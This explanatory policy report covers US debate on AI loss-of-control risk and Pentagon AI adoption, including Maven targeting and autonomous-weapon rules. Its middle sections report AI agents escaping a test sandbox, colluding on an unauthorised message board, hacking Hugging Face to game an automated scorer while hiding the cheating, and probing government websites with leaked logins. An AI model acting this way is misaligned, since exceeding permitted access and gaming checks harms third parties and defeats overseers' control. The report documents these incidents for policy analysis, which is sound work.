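Beall and Atkinson disagree about how likely catastrophe is, and nobody has data that could settle the question. Both still want the government to pay for safety research, which is worth funding even if the danger is small. Their disagreement matters more for measures such as a treaty with China or a government takeover of AI companies, which are hard to justify unless the danger is both serious and fairly near.

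Another lawmaker at the roundtable, Virginia Republican John McGuire, had almost the opposite worry about control. He feared that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop US forces from taking it, because its makers had given it scruples that commanders didn't share.

### What the President and serving officials have said

Trump dismissed the threat on 14 September 2026, writing on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was replying to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown two days earlier and worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against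 AI. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that Americans should not be "scared of anything". He compares the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse in The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. Vance implied that the companies stood to gain from regulation, whereas Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would seek rules that could bankrupt it. A company's motives are a good reason to read its proposals closely, but they don't show whether its systems can escape control.

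Pentagon leaders spoke mostly about China. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States could not lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian account of a Politico story. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes Stanley as saying on 23 September that any technology carries risks but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a reasonable objection to an American slowdown that China ignores, but it does not apply to a joint one, such as the international pause that Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate.

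Trump ruled that out after meeting Xi a few days later. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year and perhaps 18 months, according to CBS News. Government testers had estimated that spring that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. If Trump's larger figure is right, it weakens his case against caution, because a country with a long lead can give up some of it to work on safety and still be ahead.

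Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has sounded more open to the concern. At his confirmation hearing in July, he said of AI that when something is "both an opportunity and a threat, you better get your arms around it", as quoted by CNN (2026). He did not say what the threat was. His task force has reportedly requested a study of how to control AI models, which is one of the few signs that serving officials regard control as a separate subject.

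### The break-in at Hugging Face

A day after Clayton's hearing, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could attack software. According to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, OpenAI's researchers had disabled some safeguards and put the models in an isolated environment with limited internet access. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

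OpenAI then let three outsiders spend six days at its offices examining what had happened, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR took no payment from OpenAI.

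Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, while others were looking for answers or login details. The agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer but seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the attack.

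This was a loss of control in a limited sense. The agents left the environment their makers had put them in and took serious actions no one had approved, which is close to Mitre's example of a system that can "break out of the box". But people stopped the attack, and the investigators describe agents trying to pass a test. They report no sign that the agents fought to stay switched on, as the system does in Mitre's extreme case. The incident contradicts the claim that the whole subject is a hoax. It is much weaker evidence for Beall's prediction that no one could contain a superintelligence, since ordinary security staff contained these agents.

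OpenAI had removed safeguards and asked the models to practise hacking, so the case is weaker evidence about AI in normal use. But OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems also continued after 13 July. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It is therefore good evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but it cannot show how close OpenAI came to losing control of its own network.

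### Agents on government websites

In September the government learned that AI agents had been operating on its own websites. On 25 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and said it was reviewing a similar case at the Education Department. The details are milder than the hacking attempts described in The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*. At Commerce, agents used login details they had found online to pull public data from the Census Bureau. At the SEC, they collected public data and posted it on an online forum. Neither agency found that the agents had reached private information.

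In the Education Department case, agents did try to break in, though crudely. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that on 17 June agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a departmental website and then tried to force their way into its database. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the agents were probably answering a benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying, and that no one had confirmed whose they were.

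Agents also probed public websites of the White House and the Department of War, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. Probing a public website falls far short of entering a military network, and Transluce found no case in its data in which agents obtained non-public information.

These cases did little harm, but they count against the objection that agents misbehave only in hacking tests, since some of these agents were apparently just looking for statistics. They also expose a weakness in Trump's idea that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail, because a president can act only on what someone reports to him. Outside researchers found the activity on government sites before OpenAI knew about it, and the attack on Hugging Face appears to have gone on for days before OpenAI noticed, according to an oversight letter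 published by Rep. Casar's office.

### How the government responded

In the White House's first response to the Hugging Face break-in, an official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. In early August Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, called for a flexible way for companies and the government to share information. He argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). AI rules do go out of date quickly, but a duty to report break-ins promptly would apply regardless of which model was involved.

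Within days of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill that would also create a Commerce Department post to oversee AI security, according to a Reuters article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July with questions about the incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation, and that the department had so far avoided its responsibility to assess the risk.

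In September the administration moved partway toward treating loss of control as a threat. When the leading companies signed the White House Accord, Vance praised working with them rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the companies' conduct "tremendous self-policing". He had also just agreed with Xi to set up the channel for AI incidents, which would be hard to explain if AI could not cause serious accidents. The administration's policy has been somewhat more cautious than Trump's language, but it still relies on companies to notice and report their own failures.

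### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Seven months before the break-in, Congress had told the Pentagon to study these questions. Four months after he chaired the hearing at which Mitre testified, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Congress put a revised version into the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026 as section 1535.

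The final text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped the definition. The committee must consider all systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. Congress also strengthened the passages on control by adding technical guardrails to the "ethical and policy guardrails" in Rounds's bill and having the committee examine whether people can override an AI system. The law never uses the phrase "loss of control", but officials could not do this work properly without addressing that risk.

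The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the CDAO and four under secretaries, one of whom oversees research and engineering. The list omits the under secretary for policy, who has a role in strategy, but the Secretary can add members.

The committee has four planning tasks:

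- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks
- forecast how current and emerging technology might lead to AGI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect military operations, training and the work of commanders
- draw up a strategy for adoption and oversight, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals

The committee must also assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of advanced AI. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish its unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027.

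On paper this is the most direct official answer to Beall and Mitre, but the committee has few resources. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. It has to meet only once a quarter, and its busy members may pass the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report without addressing the hard disagreements. But the committee has the deputy secretary's authority behind it, and it has eleven months after the report to put its findings into practice.

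The law required Hegseth to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that he had done so or that it had met. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced anything since, and the committee's report is due in about eight weeks. The committee may still exist, because the law does not require the department to announce it. But Stanley, whom the law makes a member, did not mention it when he testified six weeks after the deadline.

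### Banks's letters and the AGI Preparedness Initiative

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has pressed the administration on the subject more than once. In a letter to Hegseth on 3 March, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested six topics for it, all concerning China. They included how large the gap is between the two countries, how Chinese leaders think about AGI, how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. He also asked whether AI might become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly and give one side a lasting lead.

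In May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, he went further in a letter to five senior officials, published in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). He wrote of "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control. He asked how the government would test for loss of control, and whether companies should have to report at once if a model tried to copy its own weights out of their systems. In June he urged officials to consider self-improving AI in any voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

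Banks rejects the kind of grand bargain that Beall wants. He argues that Beijing has a history of breaking its commitments and that AI agreements would be harder to monitor than nuclear ones. He proposes instead that the United States discuss a measure with China only if it would be worth adopting alone, even if China cheated. Better security for model weights would pass this test, but a mutual slowdown probably would not, because most of its supporters think its value depends on both sides complying. The test protects the United States from being deceived, but it also excludes the agreements that would do most to ease a race.

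Banks faces the same difficulty as Beall over speed. He says America "must reach" AI that outperforms people at AI research before China does. At that point, systems might begin to improve faster than anyone could check them, so rushing to get there first would increase the danger he describes elsewhere in the letter.

In June, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a larger and more permanent programme than the steering committee. His addition to the next annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the CDAO. The office would define levels of AGI, taking account of a model's autonomy and capacity for strategic deception. It would run war games on AGI crises, write response plans involving AI companies and data centre operators, and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. A separate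 group of analysts would follow China's progress. Generals, admirals and senior civilians would take courses covering AI safety, alignment and control.

Harrigan also wants the CDAO to assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI. Such a project would resemble the government takeover that Beall reserves for emergencies, but Harrigan asks only for a study. His proposed initiative would take effect only as part of an enacted law.

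It would give the Pentagon several things that the steering committee lacks, including its own hiring authority, standards for technical staff and annual reports to Congress on measurable goals. The war games and response plans would also cover much of the contingency planning that Mitre recommended. The drawback is that the CDAO would have to prepare for the failure of systems that it is under pressure to deliver.

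## How quickly is the military adopting AI, and why?

Much of the pressure on the CDAO to deliver comes from a memo of 9 January 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Since then, the Pentagon has offered commercial chatbots to about three million people, and the United States has fought a war against Iran in which AI software helped organise thousands of strikes. Adoption has been quickest in office work, where most mistakes are easy to fix, but in Iran the military also used AI for targeting, where mistakes are much harder to fix.

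### Hegseth's strategy memo

Hegseth built the strategy around seven "pace-setting projects", set out in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Field | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | AI agents help to manage battles, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes |
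| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Faster and better simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff the leading AI models, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Write a playbook for building and deploying AI agents securely |

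Each project has a single accountable leader and must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief. The projects had six months, until 9 July, to demonstrate a first version to its intended users. Some of the aims are easy to check, such as giving three million people access to AI models, but Project Grant's aim is so vague that it is hard to say what would count as failure.

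Hegseth also told the CDAO to get new models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that don't meaningfully use AI or autonomy now face a budget review. Every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" of the model, a demand that was central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

The orders to remove barriers may matter most in the long run. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes limits on data sharing, slow contracting and hiring, testing and certification, and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Most of the Pentagon's rules on AI, including the 2020 ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons,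 are department policy rather than statute, and the memo lists no exceptions to the board's power.

Hegseth was blunter in a speech about the strategy. The Air Force's Air University quotes him as listing "test and evaluation" among the barriers and adding, "we are blowing up these barriers." The memo's passage on "Responsible AI" covers ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on military use, but not testing or accountability, which were central to the 2020 principles. Hegseth also tells the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

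The military can remove some barriers to adopting AI without losing much protection. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that do part of the paperwork for authorisations to operate, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. If that works, the paperwork will take less time and the security review will stay in place. Waiving a test loses more protection, because nobody learns what the test would have found.

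### Is moving slowly the bigger risk?

Hegseth offers no evidence for his claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A good argument for it could start with Ukraine, where each side keeps changing its drones and jamming equipment in response to the other. Owen West, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, told a House subcommittee in May that these changes decide who is winning from month to month and sometimes from week to week (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*, transcript). An army that tests a system for two years may field it after the enemy has changed the threat it was built to counter.

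Testing also misses faults that appear only in use, so a system that reaches troops early and is repaired quickly may become reliable sooner than one that stays in the laboratory. Newer models tend to make fewer mistakes than older ones, so a rule against outdated models can improve safety as well as speed. Delay also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify the soldiers whom better software would have warned. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team defending the administration's approach went further, arguing that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later.

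The main objection is that an unreliable system can also be slow. If a targeting tool often gives bad answers, its users have to check each one by hand or stop using it, and either way they lose the time it was supposed to save. Unnoticed faults are worse, since the software repeats the same mistake in every headquarters that runs it. A missile that hits the wrong building may kill civilians or friendly troops, and it leaves the real target standing. The other team in the Belfer Center debate added that a rush for decisive advantage could lead to escalation.

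Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of deployment, "not by reliability or performance". This is mostly fair, since the monthly reports focus on how fast projects deploy and update their systems. Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact" and says that future funding will depend largely on impact and usage, but in the public text he does not ask for a count of how often systems fail.

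The right balance between speed and testing depends on the use. Hegseth applies the same rule to drafting job descriptions, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, and to strikes, which nobody can undo. The Pentagon could keep most of the speed he wants by deploying quickly where staff can easily spot and reverse errors, and testing for longer where they can't.

### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what?

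The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. About 80,000 of its staff were using commercial AI tools at the time. By June 2026, 1.5 million were using them, or about 43% of a workforce of 3.5 million, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Officials have described these users in different ways. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The same month, the Department of War announced only that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the platform, which would include anyone who tried it once.

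The number of prompts fits the second description better. Michael told the House subcommittee that 1.4 million users had sent 69 million prompts in the first five months, or about 49 each. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported that the platform had passed one million users by 9 February. If those users had each sent one prompt a day from then until the hearing in May, they alone would have sent about 90 million, so most users probably did not use the platform daily that spring.

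Use of GenAI.mil seems to have grown since. Graham (2026) reports a September figure of more than 2 million users in one week, which is more than half the workforce. This is the best sign so far that the platform has become a regular tool.

Even so, user numbers are a poor measure of how useful the platform is. Collins (2026) writes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that the Pentagon "mandated" its use, so some people may open it because their boss expects them to. Some of the growth may also come from staff who already used older military chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. The department has set up a task force that places technical experts in units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to build AI into their routines. It may learn more about what helps from that work than from counting accounts.

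Most known uses are clerical. Staff use AI to write memos, make slides and draft award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. By May they had built about 100,000 custom agents for particular tasks. Michael's favourite example is a yearly report to Congress, which he said would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. One of his subordinates, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used the platform to produce its best report in five years.

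Neither man offered an independent check of quality, and Rogelberg writes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good. Using AI for reports to Congress is risky because lawmakers rely on them to supervise the Pentagon, and a figure invented by a chatbot could mislead them. They required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Michael said that the platform has guardrails and clear written policies, and compared the risk to that of a web browser, although a browser doesn't write reports. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and there was still a waiting list.

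Some early users worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive data. One defence official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 1 September that models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were joining Gemini. The Pentagon had announced the ChatGPT deal almost seven months earlier, on 9 February. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing supplier's model, but the wait was much longer than the 30 days Hegseth wants.

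### Classified networks and the AI budget

GenAI.mil began as an unclassified system, so staff could not use it for secret plans or intelligence. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which was in dispute with the department, was not among them.

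It is less clear how much of this technology people can use. Stanley, who runs the CDAO, told the House subcommittee that work on the secret and top-secret networks was "ongoing" and needed more custom engineering. At the end of June he still described a classified version of GenAI.mil as a plan. Edwards, citing Defense One, reports that the platform already hosts tools from seven of the eight companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's tiers for classified data. Both accounts could be true if specialists have some of the tools while most staff with clearances are still waiting.

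Computing power is one limit on how quickly the military can adopt AI. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested nearly $30 billion for a programme called AI Arsenal, to buy supercomputers and modernise the buildings, power and networks that support them. It requested about $54 billion more for autonomous systems such as drones. Michael argues that the department can't simply rent more space from cloud companies, because secret work needs machines that are cut off from other networks. He also worries that local opposition to data centres will slow construction in the United States but not in China.

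The request includes much more new money for running AI than for research for future weapons. Don Bacon, the Nebraska Republican who chairs the subcommittee, asked Michael about cuts to the armed services' science and technology programmes. Michael called science and technology spending "largely flat" and said he had received authority over the services' research budgets too late to influence this request.

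### What Maven does between sensor and strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to have software spot objects in drone video. At the time, a typical intelligence analyst spent 16 hours a day watching this footage for small signs of danger. The project looked straightforward in theory, Stanley told the House subcommittee, but the military's systems did not connect. Often the best link between them was a person in a swivel chair turning from one screen to the next.

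The present version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir and combines more than 150 streams of data. Bloomberg described its place in the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it, in an investigation that also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In outline, the process works like this:

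1. Sensors and intelligence agencies supply images and other data, including database entries on what each known site is.
2. Maven brings the data together. Its AI tools help to identify and classify objects, and point out possible targets.
3. Staff use Maven to draw up a list of proposed targets that suits the aims of the operation. This used to take hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.
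4. Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers review the proposals, and a commander decides whether to strike.
5. A crew launches the weapon.

A person still decides whether to use force, but how much that protects anyone depends on what the person can check. A commander who sees a site labelled as a naval base, with hundreds more sites waiting, can judge whether a naval base is worth hitting but is unlikely to discover that the label is wrong. At the hearing, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, told Stanley that Maven can shape who lives and dies even though a human makes the final choice. Stanley replied that policies much older than AI already govern the use of lethal force. He added that people and AI both make mistakes on their own, and that combining them leads to faster and better decisions.

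Michael has described a smaller role for AI. He said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that software helps with timing, for example by accounting for the weather and the position of friendly forces. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff fed possible targets into Maven, which produced a list of recommended first-day targets. Both accounts could be true if people had chosen the sites earlier and Maven helped to rank them. But a ranking affects which targets the military hits first and how closely anyone examines them, so "independent" is too strong.

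### How fast was the targeting in Iran?

Stanley told the House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At a conference the same year, he said that the military had been hitting "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days", according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. US forces did hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but they averaged about 320 a day over the other 37 days.

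Stanley compared this pace with that of a single fire support cell, which coordinates artillery and air strikes for a ground force. The Army teaches such a cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day. Even the true average is about 25 times higher than that, but Stanley was comparing one cell with an entire campaign of aircraft, ships and missile units, so his figures don't show how much of the difference came from Maven.

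The monitoring group Airwars found that the campaign hit far more sites in its first days than any recent US or Israeli campaign, The Intercept (2026) reported. Stanley also told Congress that "what once took days now takes seconds", but he did not say which step he meant. Bloomberg's sources described a smaller change, from hours to minutes, and only for preparing the list. None of these figures measures how many of the 13,000 targets the military identified correctly.

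### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

Outdated intelligence is the best-documented cause. The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were taken down and public entrances were opened, according to Just Security, citing reporting by The New York Times. Satellite images that anyone could buy showed a painted sports field and bright walls. But the target data the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to Central Command, which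 ran the campaign, still labelled the building as part of the base. One US analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

Some officials also blame commanders. Three sources told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said the platform staff use to develop targets had contained alerts about this.

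Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. The staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which officers overrode alerts. Perhaps the platform flagged an entry as old but could not detect that the site had become a school. The two sets of sources may also have been describing different software or different people.

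A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Since the strike, though, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that it was possible to build the check that staff had imagined, though it does not show that the old version malfunctioned.

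The military made mistakes like this before it had AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on faulty maps and databases. In Minab, software and a tight schedule changed how many targets staff handled and how long they had for each. Maven could compile a target list in minutes, but checking whether a ten-year-old label was still true took as long as before. The teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm could have reviewed the site, but Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and none of the teams did.

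The strike therefore supports the objection to Hegseth's rule more than the rule itself. Taking a day to recheck old entries might have saved more than 150 lives, although officials would answer that the delay might also have given Iran time to respond. Almost all of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own office to a contractor or a commander.

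### Has the Pentagon published its findings?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings on the strike on an Iranian school by early December 2026. In March several news organisations reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and called the strike a targeting mistake (summarised in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*). Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

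More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said on 14 July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

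By then the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, officials told Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October Hegseth's advisers told some staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

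Both chambers of Congress have put language in their drafts of the next annual defence bill to force the report's release. The House version, which Jacobs wrote, would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee, but would not require the department to publish it. The Pentagon could also easily delay sending the report, because the 30 days do not start until it says the investigation is finished.

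## What rules govern autonomous weapons?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the armed services to build weapons that leave room for human judgement and to get senior officials' approval for the most autonomous ones, but it doesn't ban any weapon. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report on how it uses the directive but has not yet put the rules into law. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite them.

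### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that they can fire without a person's approval but a person can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

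Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated its guidance is. A missile that steers itself to a tank its crew has chosen is semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may also search for possible targets, identify and rank them, and time the shot, as long as an operator selects the target. A specific target group is, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so an operator who sends a weapon to hunt for any tank of that model has not selected a target under the directive.

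The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably covers most targeting software, including the kind that helped staff draw up target lists in the war against Iran.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, takes this to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a person might study an area, decide that an attack there is lawful and launch a weapon that then works alone. A person does not have to approve each shot, since that would rule out every autonomous weapon and the directive has a procedure for approving such weapons.

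The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. The argument is reasonable, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a town may have an hour and thousands of civilians below. But without a minimum standard, it is hard to show that a commander has used too little judgement.

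Other parts of the directive make the phrase more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request new input from an operator. Its controls must make clear what the weapon will do, what the operator has to do, and how to switch functions on and off.

Pentagon spokespeople describe a stricter rule than the written one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive takes a similar position. "In the loop" usually means that a person makes the final choice of target, which is roughly how the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon. The statement may accurately describe current practice, but the directive allows more autonomy than that.

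### Which weapons skip the senior review?

Every autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless it falls into one of these groups:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles and drones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
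- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if the military does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Autonomous weapons that select people as targets are never exempt from the review. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and human judgement.

### A loitering munition goes through the reviews

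Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds a target. This one would use a camera to recognise mobile air-defence launchers and dive on the first one it detected, without contacting anyone.

1. The Army classifies it. The operator chooses an area and a type of vehicle, and a type is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It attacks and carries explosives, so no exemption applies. Adding a mode in which the operator approves each target would not change this.
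2. Before formal development, the Army asks for a first review. The under secretary for policy, the research and engineering chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve, which gives each of them a veto. They check whether the design allows for human judgement, keeps to limits of time and place, takes account of things that are not targets, and keeps the chance and consequences of failure low. They also need test plans, plans for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review. For this munition they might ask how it tells a launcher from a fuel lorry, and what it does if it finds neither.
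3. The Army builds and tests the munition, then asks for a second review before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. This time the officials need results where they had accepted plans. Tests must cover realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures, which might include decoy launchers, and must show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it misbehaves. Operators need suitable training and controls they understand. Lawyers must have finished their review, and the Army needs a way to notice when conditions change after fielding.
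4. A year later the Army wants the munition to attack supply lorries as well. If the new targets take it substantially outside the original approval, it goes through both reviews again.

A working group with members from the testing office, the CDAO, the general counsel's office and the Joint Staff advises the reviewers.

If a war starts between the two reviews, the Army may not want to wait for the second. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. On a plain reading, however, the waiver lifts only the senior reviews. The Army would still have to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and allow for human judgement, because those duties are in other parts of the directive.

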